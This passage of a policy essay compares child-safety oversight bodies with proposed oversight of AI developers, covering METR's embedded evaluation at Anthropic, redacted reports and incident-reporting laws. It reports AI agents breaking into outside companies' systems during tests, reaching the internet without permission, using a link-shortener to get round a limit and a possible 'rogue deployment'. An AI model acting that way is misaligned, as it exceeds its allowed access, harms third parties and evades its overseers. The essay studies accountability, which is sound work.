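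The Victorian scheme has had serious problems. AAP reported that the commission had received no extra funding for the scheme since 2017, although notifications had risen by 178%. If the budget stayed flat, funding per notification fell by almost two-thirds, even before inflation. The scheme came under scrutiny after police charged a Melbourne childcare worker with sexually abusing eight victims. A review then found gaps in how child-safety bodies shared information, and the government decided to send notifications to a different regulator, according to the law firm CBP (2026). A legal duty to notify achieves little if the people who receive notifications can't keep up or don't pass on what they learn.

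### The Church of England's board

Wilkinson's *Review of the Independent Safeguarding Board* (2023) traced many of the board's troubles to how quickly it was created. Its designer had at most two and a half months, over Christmas and during a pandemic lockdown, and no background in safeguarding, the Church's term for protecting children and vulnerable adults. The pressure to move quickly came mainly from the Archbishop of Canterbury. The Archbishops' Council, a charity that coordinates the Church's national work, approved the plan in February 2021.

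While the bishops were considering the board, one of them asked what would happen if the Church's own safeguarding staff rejected its proposals. Senior staff replied that the Council's members, as charity trustees, could not give up their responsibility for safeguarding until the law changed, so they couldn't promise to follow the board's decisions. The board would be only partly independent at first, and a later body would be more independent. The senior staff gave this frank answer only to the bishop who had asked, while everyone else saw a board with "Independent" in its name.

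The board's three members were part-time contractors, and the Council could end their contracts on two weeks' notice. The Council also paid the board's costs and employed its support staff. Wilkinson doubted that the board had any legal existence of its own. The board began work without an agreement on access to Church files, and nobody had settled who was legally responsible for the personal data it held. Its members wrote their own terms of reference, which a Church steering group endorsed. The Council never approved them, and most Council members didn't know about them.

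The first big dispute was inside the board. The chair stepped back in August 2022 during an investigation of data breaches. The other two members, the survivor advocate and the independent member, refused to meet the chair until they knew how serious the breaches were. They later voted to remove the chair under rules the chair had never accepted. Wilkinson thought that their concern was reasonable, but that their behaviour was intransigent and they had no power to remove anyone.

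In March 2023 the Council decided to replace the chair. It appointed an acting chair, who already led another Church safeguarding panel, without consulting the other two members. Eventually 76 survivors asked the board not to share their data with the acting chair. Wilkinson considered this appointment the most significant short-term cause of the board's end. She thought the two members could reasonably expect the Council to take account of the appointment procedure in their terms of reference, but she also thought the Council was correct that their contracts let it appoint anyone it liked.

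On 24 May the two members served a formal dispute notice and briefed the press before discussing it with the Council. A week later the Council voted 11 to 3 to end the contracts unless the two sides could agree. On 16 June the members suggested a compromise in which the acting chair would keep working on the design of the permanent body. Both archbishops were among those who wanted to wait, but the Council voted 11 to 4 to go ahead. On 21 June it emailed the termination letters at 12:03 and announced the closure about an hour later.

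Several reviews of survivors' cases were unfinished. The independent member asked for a delay so that someone could prepare these survivors for the news, and the Council refused. At least one survivor learned of the closure from a website. Wilkinson found the refusal unreasonable and noted that the Council had made no formal assessment of the risk to these survivors.

### Two explanations for the closure

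The Council explained that its working relationship with the two members had broken down and that the dispute was delaying a permanent body. Council members also told the General Synod, the Church's legislature, that the board had concentrated on individual survivors and neglected its main task of scrutinising the national system. The Council's auditors had told its members that they had a duty to check how the board spent its money.

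The two members believed the Council had obstructed them. They cited the long delay in getting access to files, the imposed chair and the loss of the board's telephone number for several months. The survivor advocate told the Synod that they had been "too independent". The independent member said that by independence the Council meant "semi-detached".

Wilkinson found no plan to obstruct the board. The telephone number, for example, had moved with an employee who changed jobs. She also saw no evidence that the Council had closed the board to stop it exposing allegations against senior clergy. But she judged the Council's arrangements "wholly inadequate" and found that they had frustrated the board's work.

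The Council commissioned her review, and its deputy legal adviser was her instructing solicitor. But the terms provided for publication from the outset and kept her interview transcripts from the Council, and she blamed the Council for most of the underlying problems. The larger weakness is that she never interviewed the two members who had made the accusations. They had questioned her terms of reference and asked for legal advice. She used their letters, the minutes and a recording of their speeches, but 11 Council members told her about the decisive meetings in person. Her findings on the board's design, which rest on contracts and minutes, are therefore stronger than her findings on motive.

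Even if every member of the Council acted in good faith, the problem remains that the Council could dismiss the people scrutinising it in the middle of their work. It had already taken a review concerning Christ Church, Oxford, away from them. Survivors could not tell whether the dismissal was honest or self-interested, and Wilkinson thought it unsurprising that some suspected the worst.

### What the Church did next

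In a February 2024 report commissioned by the archbishops, Alexis Jay, who had chaired IICSA, the abuse inquiry for England and Wales, recommended moving safeguarding out of the Church of England's control altogether. *Jay calls for root-and-branch reform of church safeguarding* (Church Times, 2024) describes her proposal for two new charities. One would take over the safeguarding work of the Church's national staff and its dioceses, or regional units. The other would scrutinise that work. She still expected the Church to pay for both, according to *Church of England safeguarding measures against abuse are 'flawed'*, so she evidently saw less risk in the Church funding safeguarding than in the Church managing it.

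The Synod accepted only part of this in February 2025. Christian Today's *Church of England General Synod backs safeguarding reforms* reports that it voted to create an outside scrutiny body and move most national safeguarding staff to an independent employer, but left diocesan and cathedral staff with their current employers. Joanne Grenfell, the bishop responsible for safeguarding, called the decision a missed opportunity in Christian Today's *Has the Church of England kicked independent safeguarding into the long grass?*, though she also thought the scrutiny body was a considerable step forward.

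A year later the Synod endorsed a revised plan by 354 votes to 1, according to Church Times' *General Synod Digest* (2026). The Diocese in Europe's *Summary of General Synod February 2026* (2026) describes the plan as a national safeguarding charity whose board has an independent majority. Premier Christian News reported that operational changes could begin by the end of 2026, but a Church representative told the House of Commons, in an answer published by Westminster Brief, that Parliament must give the reforms final approval. The new charity does not appear to have started work by early December.

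Leaving diocesan staff in place is still contentious. A July 2026 review of one survivor's case found that safeguarding culture varied widely between dioceses and depended heavily on local leaders. It backed a fully independent body, according to *Independent review finds Church of England safeguarding response re-traumatised abuse survivor*.

### Powers that the institution cannot withdraw

The New South Wales guardian and the Church's board both supervised institutions that kept handling their own cases. The main difference is that a school in New South Wales can't end the guardian's involvement, however badly the two get on.

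| | New South Wales scheme | Church of England board |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens an investigation | The institution must; the guardian also can | The board could review cases; the Council withdrew one |
| Scope | Defined in the Act | General wording in contracts, later disputed |
| Control of evidence | The institution, but the guardian can investigate for itself | Church bodies, with no standing agreement to share |
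| Payment and dismissal | Institutions pay their investigators but can't dismiss the guardian | The Council paid, and could dismiss on two weeks' notice |
| Publication | The guardian publishes yearly totals | The board published some of its reports |
| Power to compel a remedy | Penalties for failing to notify; the state can bar workers | Recommendations that the Church could decline |

Some of the board's problems would have arisen under any law, since three part-time members who can't work together will get little done. But a statute would have settled who appointed the chair and what files the board could see, two of the main things the members fought about.

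A better contract could also have helped. In March 2023 the survivor advocate and the independent member proposed turning the board into a separate company, with protection against the Council cancelling its contract without cause. The Council welcomed the proposal as a start but wanted more work on its cost and accountability. The US Olympic Committee had shown that an institution can bind itself in advance, at least for a single report. Continuous oversight is harder to secure this way, because an institution has to keep renewing its consent after it has seen what the overseer does. METR's work at AI developers also depends on the developers renewing their consent.

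A statute does not guarantee an overseer's independence from everyone. A childcare centre could not dismiss the Victorian commission, but the commission depended for its budget on a government that also runs institutions for children.

### What a notification scheme for AI would need

Existing laws require AI developers to notify authorities of some incidents. A scheme like the one in New South Wales would go further by having a public body monitor the investigation that follows.

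A reportable conduct scheme for AI developers would first need to define what they must report. They should have to report any evidence that an incident may have happened, because understanding the cause could take months. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. If that had counted, a notice would have been due in early June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 27 June would have required another by about 7 July, the day testing resumed. An overseer with both notices might have connected them, which OpenAI's leaders failed to do. But it might still not have acted in time, since the agents found the Hugging Face credentials only three days after testing resumed.

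The duty could not depend only on what the chief executive knows, because warnings can get held up at lower levels, as they did at OpenAI. The scheme would have to specify who must pass warnings up and require the developer to keep the relevant transcripts as soon as anyone does.

An interim report after six weeks would suit AI incidents well, since Anthropic took about that long to replace its first explanation. A developer could also explain its experiments to the overseer before announcing a conclusion.

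The overseer would need staff who could question those experiments, the power to demand transcripts and access to the models, and the authority to take over an investigation or order a second one. It could exempt trivial cases, such as an agent using a link-shortening service to get around a limit, and ask for a yearly count of them instead. Because there are only a few leading developers, it might have far fewer serious cases than the New South Wales guardian and could examine each one more closely.

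It would also have to publish more than the guardian does. Yearly totals may be enough for a parent who trusts the regulator, but Hugging Face's customers couldn't have learned from them what happened or whether OpenAI's account was accurate.

The main weakness is that an overseer learns only of what someone reports. In New South Wales, a child, a parent or a colleague can complain even if the head of a school stays silent, but the victim of an AI agent often cannot. Because the duty to notify starts only when the developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to notify. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, and a seven-day deadline would not have started until then.

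The scheme would therefore have to make developers search, and let the overseer search too. Spot checks of random transcripts would not be enough. Anthropic looked through about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents. If those incidents took up seven transcripts, an overseer who read a random million would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/481)⁷ ≈ 1.4%

of coming across even one of them. Reading a random fifth, the proportion of readings that Gujarat's inspectors repeated, would raise the chance to about 79%, but it would mean reading 96 million transcripts and recognising an incident whenever one appeared.

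A targeted search would do better. The overseer could search the whole collection for outside addresses, stolen passwords or attempts to get around a block, and compare the results with what the developer had reported. The overseer would need access to the company's systems even when there was no known incident, which is a much bigger demand than requiring the developer to send a form within seven days.

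## METR's access to Anthropic and the redacted report

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to give outsiders standing access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

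This is embedded evaluation. An evaluator who already works inside a company can learn what records exist and whom to ask, and may notice a problem that nobody has reported, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident mostly sees the records that the company considers relevant. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators for every leading developer. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

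METR does not appear to have published anything about Claude's misbehaviour under the new arrangement by early December. The best evidence of what to expect from the arrangement is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

### From a veto to a right of disclosure

Some of METR's older agreements required it to submit its reports to the developer for approval, so the developer could block one it disliked. METR removed that condition for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's raw chains of thought, and see confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. The report concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of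 agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made the deployment withstand a serious effort to stop it.

The companies could withhold non-public information from this report but could not veto the report itself. METR also allowed any participant to withdraw without an announcement until the participant had approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether any others joined and left.

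An exit of this kind can mislead readers even if the evaluator is always honest. Suppose METR assessed 100 companies and found serious problems at 20, and half of those 20 withdrew. The public would read 90 reports, 10 of them critical, and would put the rate of serious problems at

10 / 90 ≈ 11%

when the true rate was 20%. A veto has the same effect.

METR admitted other compromises in the pilot. It mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to one. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the assessment, which is ordinary editorial care. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. That probably helped keep all four involved, but a company that lags behind its rivals has more reason to improve if the public can see that it is behind.

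The pilot produced little new information about incidents. METR analysed 44, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from the system cards that accompany Anthropic's models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger number may only mean that it publishes more. The participating companies shared only two incidents, anonymously. METR could test the models itself, but it depended on the companies to volunteer incidents and could not rule out that they had withheld or missed much more severe ones.

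On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. The two organisations had arranged the review under the older terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed it. It came out five days after the announcement about employee-like access, so readers could easily have mistaken it for the first result of the new arrangement.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study of its research speed, which came out on 5 November. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on what it had removed.

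### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time over that period. Most of it took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the study only partly tests that arrangement.

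The team saw material that AI companies normally guard closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this material, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in each area of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.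 Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI caused 80% of the increase, and Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the first burst of acceleration in late 2025.

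On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had written on the subject in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's access was most useful to the public in this review. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in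 the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was not false, but it chose the more reassuring way to describe an estimate that was almost exactly at the threshold, and it left out the company's doubts. An outsider could notice this only by reading both documents, and needed permission to describe the difference between them.

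### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a statement that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

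By contrast, the *Frontier Risk Report* had stated at the start that, unless the text noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Because of the notice in the November report, its readers know that the published evidence is only part of what METR relied on. If METR had lacked the right to disclose this, they would have assumed that the benchmark trend was the whole case, and might have dismissed METR's conclusion as relying too heavily on an index that gave 1.4 under one method and 1.9 under another.

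The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, see how much it changes with the method and form their own view of the doubling. They have much less evidence for judging METR's view of what comes next. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The public therefore has to trust METR's answer to what is arguably the most important question in the report.

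METR found the redacted material more informative than the published evidence, so Mowshowitz may be right to infer that it makes a stronger case. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. Readers cannot see the redacted material, so they have to trust METR's judgement most where that material is ambiguous.

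Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds up research would increase the danger. Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An altruistic company and a selfish one would have removed much the same passages, so outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

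The fact that Anthropic allowed an alarming conclusion to appear does not prove much either. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company planned to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. News that its models are helping to build their own successors may please investors as well as worry regulators. Anthropic's admission in September that it had released the less aligned version of Mythos 5 is much better evidence of candour, because that news seems unlikely to have pleased anyone.

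### The committee that asked for the full version

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business, innovation, science and trade committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company a week to supply it or justify each redaction.

White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on the last day. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the report or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions. She added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

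Byrne answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

His point is good. Members of Parliament do not train AI models, so the reason White gave applies to them only if they leak what they read. Leaks do happen, and a committee of politicians is not set up to protect technical secrets from competitors or foreign governments. But Anthropic did not make that argument in its letter, and the risk can be reduced. The committee's members could read the report at Anthropic's London office without taking copies. Or AISI, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could read it for them and advise whether the redactions went further than necessary. AISI would be less suited to judging METR itself,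 because it is one of METR's donors.

Byrne's letters are requests, and Anthropic has so far treated them as such. A subpoena would not depend on the company's consent, and Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, backed a proposal that the US Congress issue one for the full report and whatever else the company knows on the subject.

The exchange also shows one benefit of METR's right to disclose redactions. Byrne knew to ask for the redacted material because METR had told the public it was missing. Anthropic then had to refuse openly and give a reason. A company that removes evidence from its own report never has to do this, because nobody outside knows what it left out.

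### Trusting METR in place of Anthropic

Readers of the November report have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, where previously they had to rely on Anthropic's judgement. This is an improvement if METR is more likely than Anthropic to publish an unwelcome finding, and there is some evidence that it is.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It then published its original review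 alongside a second version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. It advised readers to use the original, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would not have done.

The November result also seems to have surprised METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR might have a bias of its own. It exists to warn people about dangerous AI, and its donors presumably care about that danger, so an alarming report could benefit it. If the result did surprise its researchers, they are less likely to have seen only what they were looking for.

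METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could lose any one company's goodwill and still pay its staff. However, it accepts large amounts of free computing from developers, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator are that it holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial part, but its reliance on Anthropic for access and models makes the operational part harder to judge.

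Apollo Research, which also tests AI models for developers, takes a different view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger and more established industries. There is also a practical case for paying them. Few organisations can raise $71 million in gifts, so a system that relies on donors will have few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a common fund would be the better way to pay them.

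METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. One conflict it has disclosed is that it works in a shared research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at the companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and thinks that under such a rule METR might have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic altogether.

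The comparison with accountants is fair, but the rule would be hard to apply in so small a field. Most of the people who can tell a misconfigured test from a misaligned model have worked with one another. Greenblatt, for example, represented Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation and is now on METR's staff list. METR could still keep anyone with a close friend or partner at Anthropic off the team that works on Anthropic, and say publicly that it had done so.

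A shortage of staff is a more immediate problem. METR lists 27 technical staff apart from its leadership. In the autumn of 2026 they were studying Anthropic's research speed, reviewing its risk report, preparing to investigate the four Claude incidents and, with Redwood, spending three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR also planned to repeat its study of several companies late in the year. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that, besides research speed, developers let METR examine their internal incidents, including whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, and whether their agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. Both subjects bear more directly on misbehaviour than research speed does, and an evaluator would probably need far more than two and a half people to keep up with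 either continuously.

Gyges' most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with banks fails here, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intends to end the arrangement, but the Church of England closed its safeguarding board without having set out to do so. METR could still publish some work if a developer shut it out. For example, it has evaluated DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without the companies' involvement. But an evaluator cannot learn about a company's unreleased models or internal incidents this way.

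Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems unlikely, because the arrangement led METR to question Anthropic's public wording and Parliament to ask for the missing evidence. The greater danger is that governments will treat embedded evaluators as a reason not to appoint inspectors with legal powers. METR describes its own pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability", so legislators should not rely on it for that.

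Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture, and it is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would make the public less dependent on METR's judgement and could ease METR's staff shortage. But a developer that can choose among several evaluators can give the interesting work to the most lenient, and METR's threat to walk away becomes somewhat less effective. Accenture is a large firm that does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. If it also earns money by helping clients use Claude, though, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and readers should know how much that business is worth.

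Readers could check METR's judgement if it published its evidence. METR's Ajeya Cotra argued for this in a personal capacity six weeks before the November report came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She thought the Hugging Face investigation had come fairly close to this standard, so that a careful reader's interpretation of the report was "about as good as mine", which is not true for readers of the November report.

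If Anthropic will not publish the evidence, it could show it to a second team. That team would read the redacted files before seeing METR's analysis, then publish its own estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it, and its view of the bottlenecks. If the two teams agreed, readers would have more than one group's judgement to support the conclusions, and if they disagreed, readers would learn how much room for interpretation the evidence left. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point to TechCrunch, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

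This would let more people see Anthropic's secrets, which is a real drawback. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But one more team would be a small addition to the six METR employees already in the building, and Anthropic has said it wants to work with several evaluators.

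## Which incidents developers disclose and what the law requires

Liam Byrne could ask Anthropic for the missing parts of METR's report because METR had said publicly that they existed. People can't ask about an incident they have never heard of, and whether a developer discloses one depends on its own interests and on the law. The laws in force in 2026 required very little disclosure.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

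In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods should find it hard to withhold that information, because buyers who know a seller has it will assume the lowest quality if the seller doesn't disclose it.

Suppose a developer has investigated an incident and everyone knows it has. The severity is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The developer can publish proof of the number or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all developers in this position stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 1 or a 2 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, so outsiders would assume 4, and developers with a 3 would publish too. Developers with a 4 would then publish for the same reason. Only developers with a 5 would stay silent, and outsiders would infer from their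 silence that the severity was 5.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down when outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to disclose. Take 100 developers, of which 50 have had no incident and cannot prove it. The other 50 have had one each, ten at every level of severity. If they all stay silent, the average severity, counting no incident as zero, is

150 / 100 = 1.5

Developers with a 1 gain by publishing. Once they have done so, the average among the 90 that remain is

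140 / 90 ≈ 1.56

which is still below 2, so nobody else comes forward. Forty of the 50 incidents stay secret, including all the worst ones. Outsiders who assume that a silent developer has nothing to hide are right more often than not.

AI incidents mostly resemble Dye's case, in which outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Victims often notice nothing, and a developer may not have searched its own transcripts. News from outside can quickly change this. Once Hugging Face had announced that an unknown AI system had broken into its servers, people knew that somebody had something to disclose. Staying silent then became much riskier for a developer that recognised its own model in the description.

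### What Google kept to itself

In May 2026, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, the contractor whose tests had also let Claude onto the internet. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes much the same faults as in Anthropic's case: an internet connection that should not have been there, and a fictional target with a real company's name. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and entered the other two with login credentials it found in public software repositories.

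*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search, which began on 23 July, may have prompted a wider check. Anthropic published its cases in July. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached an outside service during an Irregular test. Google made no public statement until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report about incidents it had known of for about seven weeks. It had contacted the three affected companies, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that it named neither them nor the Gemini model involved.

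Heather Adkins, a Google vice president responsible for security, said Google had not disclosed Gemini's break-ins at three other companies because "the model acted appropriately". Google says Gemini stopped each time it identified its target as real, and Gemini reportedly took no information. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure.

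Stopping counts in Gemini's favour. But Anthropic was also reassured by a model that stopped, until its re-runs showed that the same model usually continued for at least ten more actions. Google has not said publicly whether it ran a similar test. If Gemini behaved as well as Google believes, Google had less to lose by publishing than Anthropic did, so Google's silence is a little puzzling. It is not strong evidence of anything worse, since no company wants headlines about its AI hacking people.

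Google's reason would be a poor general rule. A developer that publishes only when it concludes that its model misbehaved is asking the public to accept every decision to clear a model without knowing there was an investigation. In July, Anthropic gave an explanation that came close to clearing its model, and it had to withdraw that explanation.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When it happened | When the public learned whose model it was |
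|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
| First three Claude break-ins | Anthropic | Earliest around April | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | Anthropic, while preparing for METR | January | 9 September |
| Three Gemini break-ins | Irregular | May | By 18 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 18 July | October |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself, and the public learned the developer's identity fastest in that case. This is what we would expect if Dye's argument is right, but five incidents or groups of incidents are too few to prove a pattern.

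### Regular reports and promised criteria

OpenAI has since begun a series of reports on misalignment in its models, and Anthropic has promised criteria for deciding which incidents to publish. A regular series makes small incidents easier to disclose, because each one no longer needs its own announcement. But readers can't tell which incidents the company left out. OpenAI had already refused to tell two members of Congress whether it knew of incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack.

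Published criteria could do more if they are specific. If Anthropic promised to publish every case in which a model enters an outsider's system without permission, within 30 days of finding it, then publishing nothing would imply that Anthropic had found no such case. Anyone who later discovered one could show that the company had broken its promise. A promise to publish "significant" incidents would add little, because Anthropic would decide what was significant. Google, for example, could have made this vaguer promise and still said nothing about Gemini.

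### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
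- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The Act's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the damage. The first item is narrow enough that it would not apply if a model copied its own weights to a stranger's server and nobody was hurt.

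The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The office must review developers' reports, but the law's section on incidents gives it no power to demand transcripts. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office can choose whether to review those reports.

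The public does not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary. Large developers must also send the office, every three months by default, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the state attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It applies to large developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue. A developer that expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught hiding an incident would face an expected fine of at most $100,000. For companies this size, the likely damage to their reputation if the concealment came out is a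 much stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, including its definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law gives a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own yearly report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

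### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It can qualify without reaching 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

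Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

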